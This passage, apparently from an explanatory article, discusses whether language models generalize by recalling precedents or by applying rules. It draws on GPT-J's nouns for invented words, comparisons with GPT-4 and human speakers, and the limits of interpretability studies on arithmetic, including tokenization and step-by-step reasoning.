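If the precedent account is right, GPT-J's answers for invented words don't fit neatly under either recall or rule. *Pepulativeness* could come largely from one close precedent, which would make it recall in the broad sense. But the program that matches GPT-J best adds up resemblances to thousands of stored words, and no single word has to decide the answer. The program can therefore generalize without a rule that anyone could write down.

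People generalize somewhat differently. Twenty-two native speakers chose nouns for the same invented words, and the precedent-based program that counted each word once matched their choices best. GPT-4 agreed with the speakers' majority choice on 44% of the *-ive* words and 40% of the *-ous* words, compared with 63% and 50% for GPT-J, so the more capable model was not more humanlike here.

### From one pass to written steps

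These internal studies cover small or older models and narrow tasks. The largest model, Llama3-70B, dates from 2024. Outsiders cannot make such measurements on closed models. The arithmetic results may also depend on how a model divides numbers into tokens. Llama 3 treats any number up to 999 as one token, whereas Gemma-2 splits numbers into digits, so a method that suits one may be impossible in the other. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calls a unified account of how language models do arithmetic an open problem.

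A more basic limit is that the arithmetic studies examined answers computed in a single pass through the network, while today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps. A model that adds 3,847 and 2,596 column by column needs only sums of two digits and a possible carry. There are just 200 of these, so it could recall them all. The whole calculation would still be a procedure, because the same steps work for numbers of any length, but much of that procedure would be in the text rather than in any one pass. An experimenter who examined only the step 7 + 6 = 13 might find pure recall and wrongly conclude that the model cannot add.
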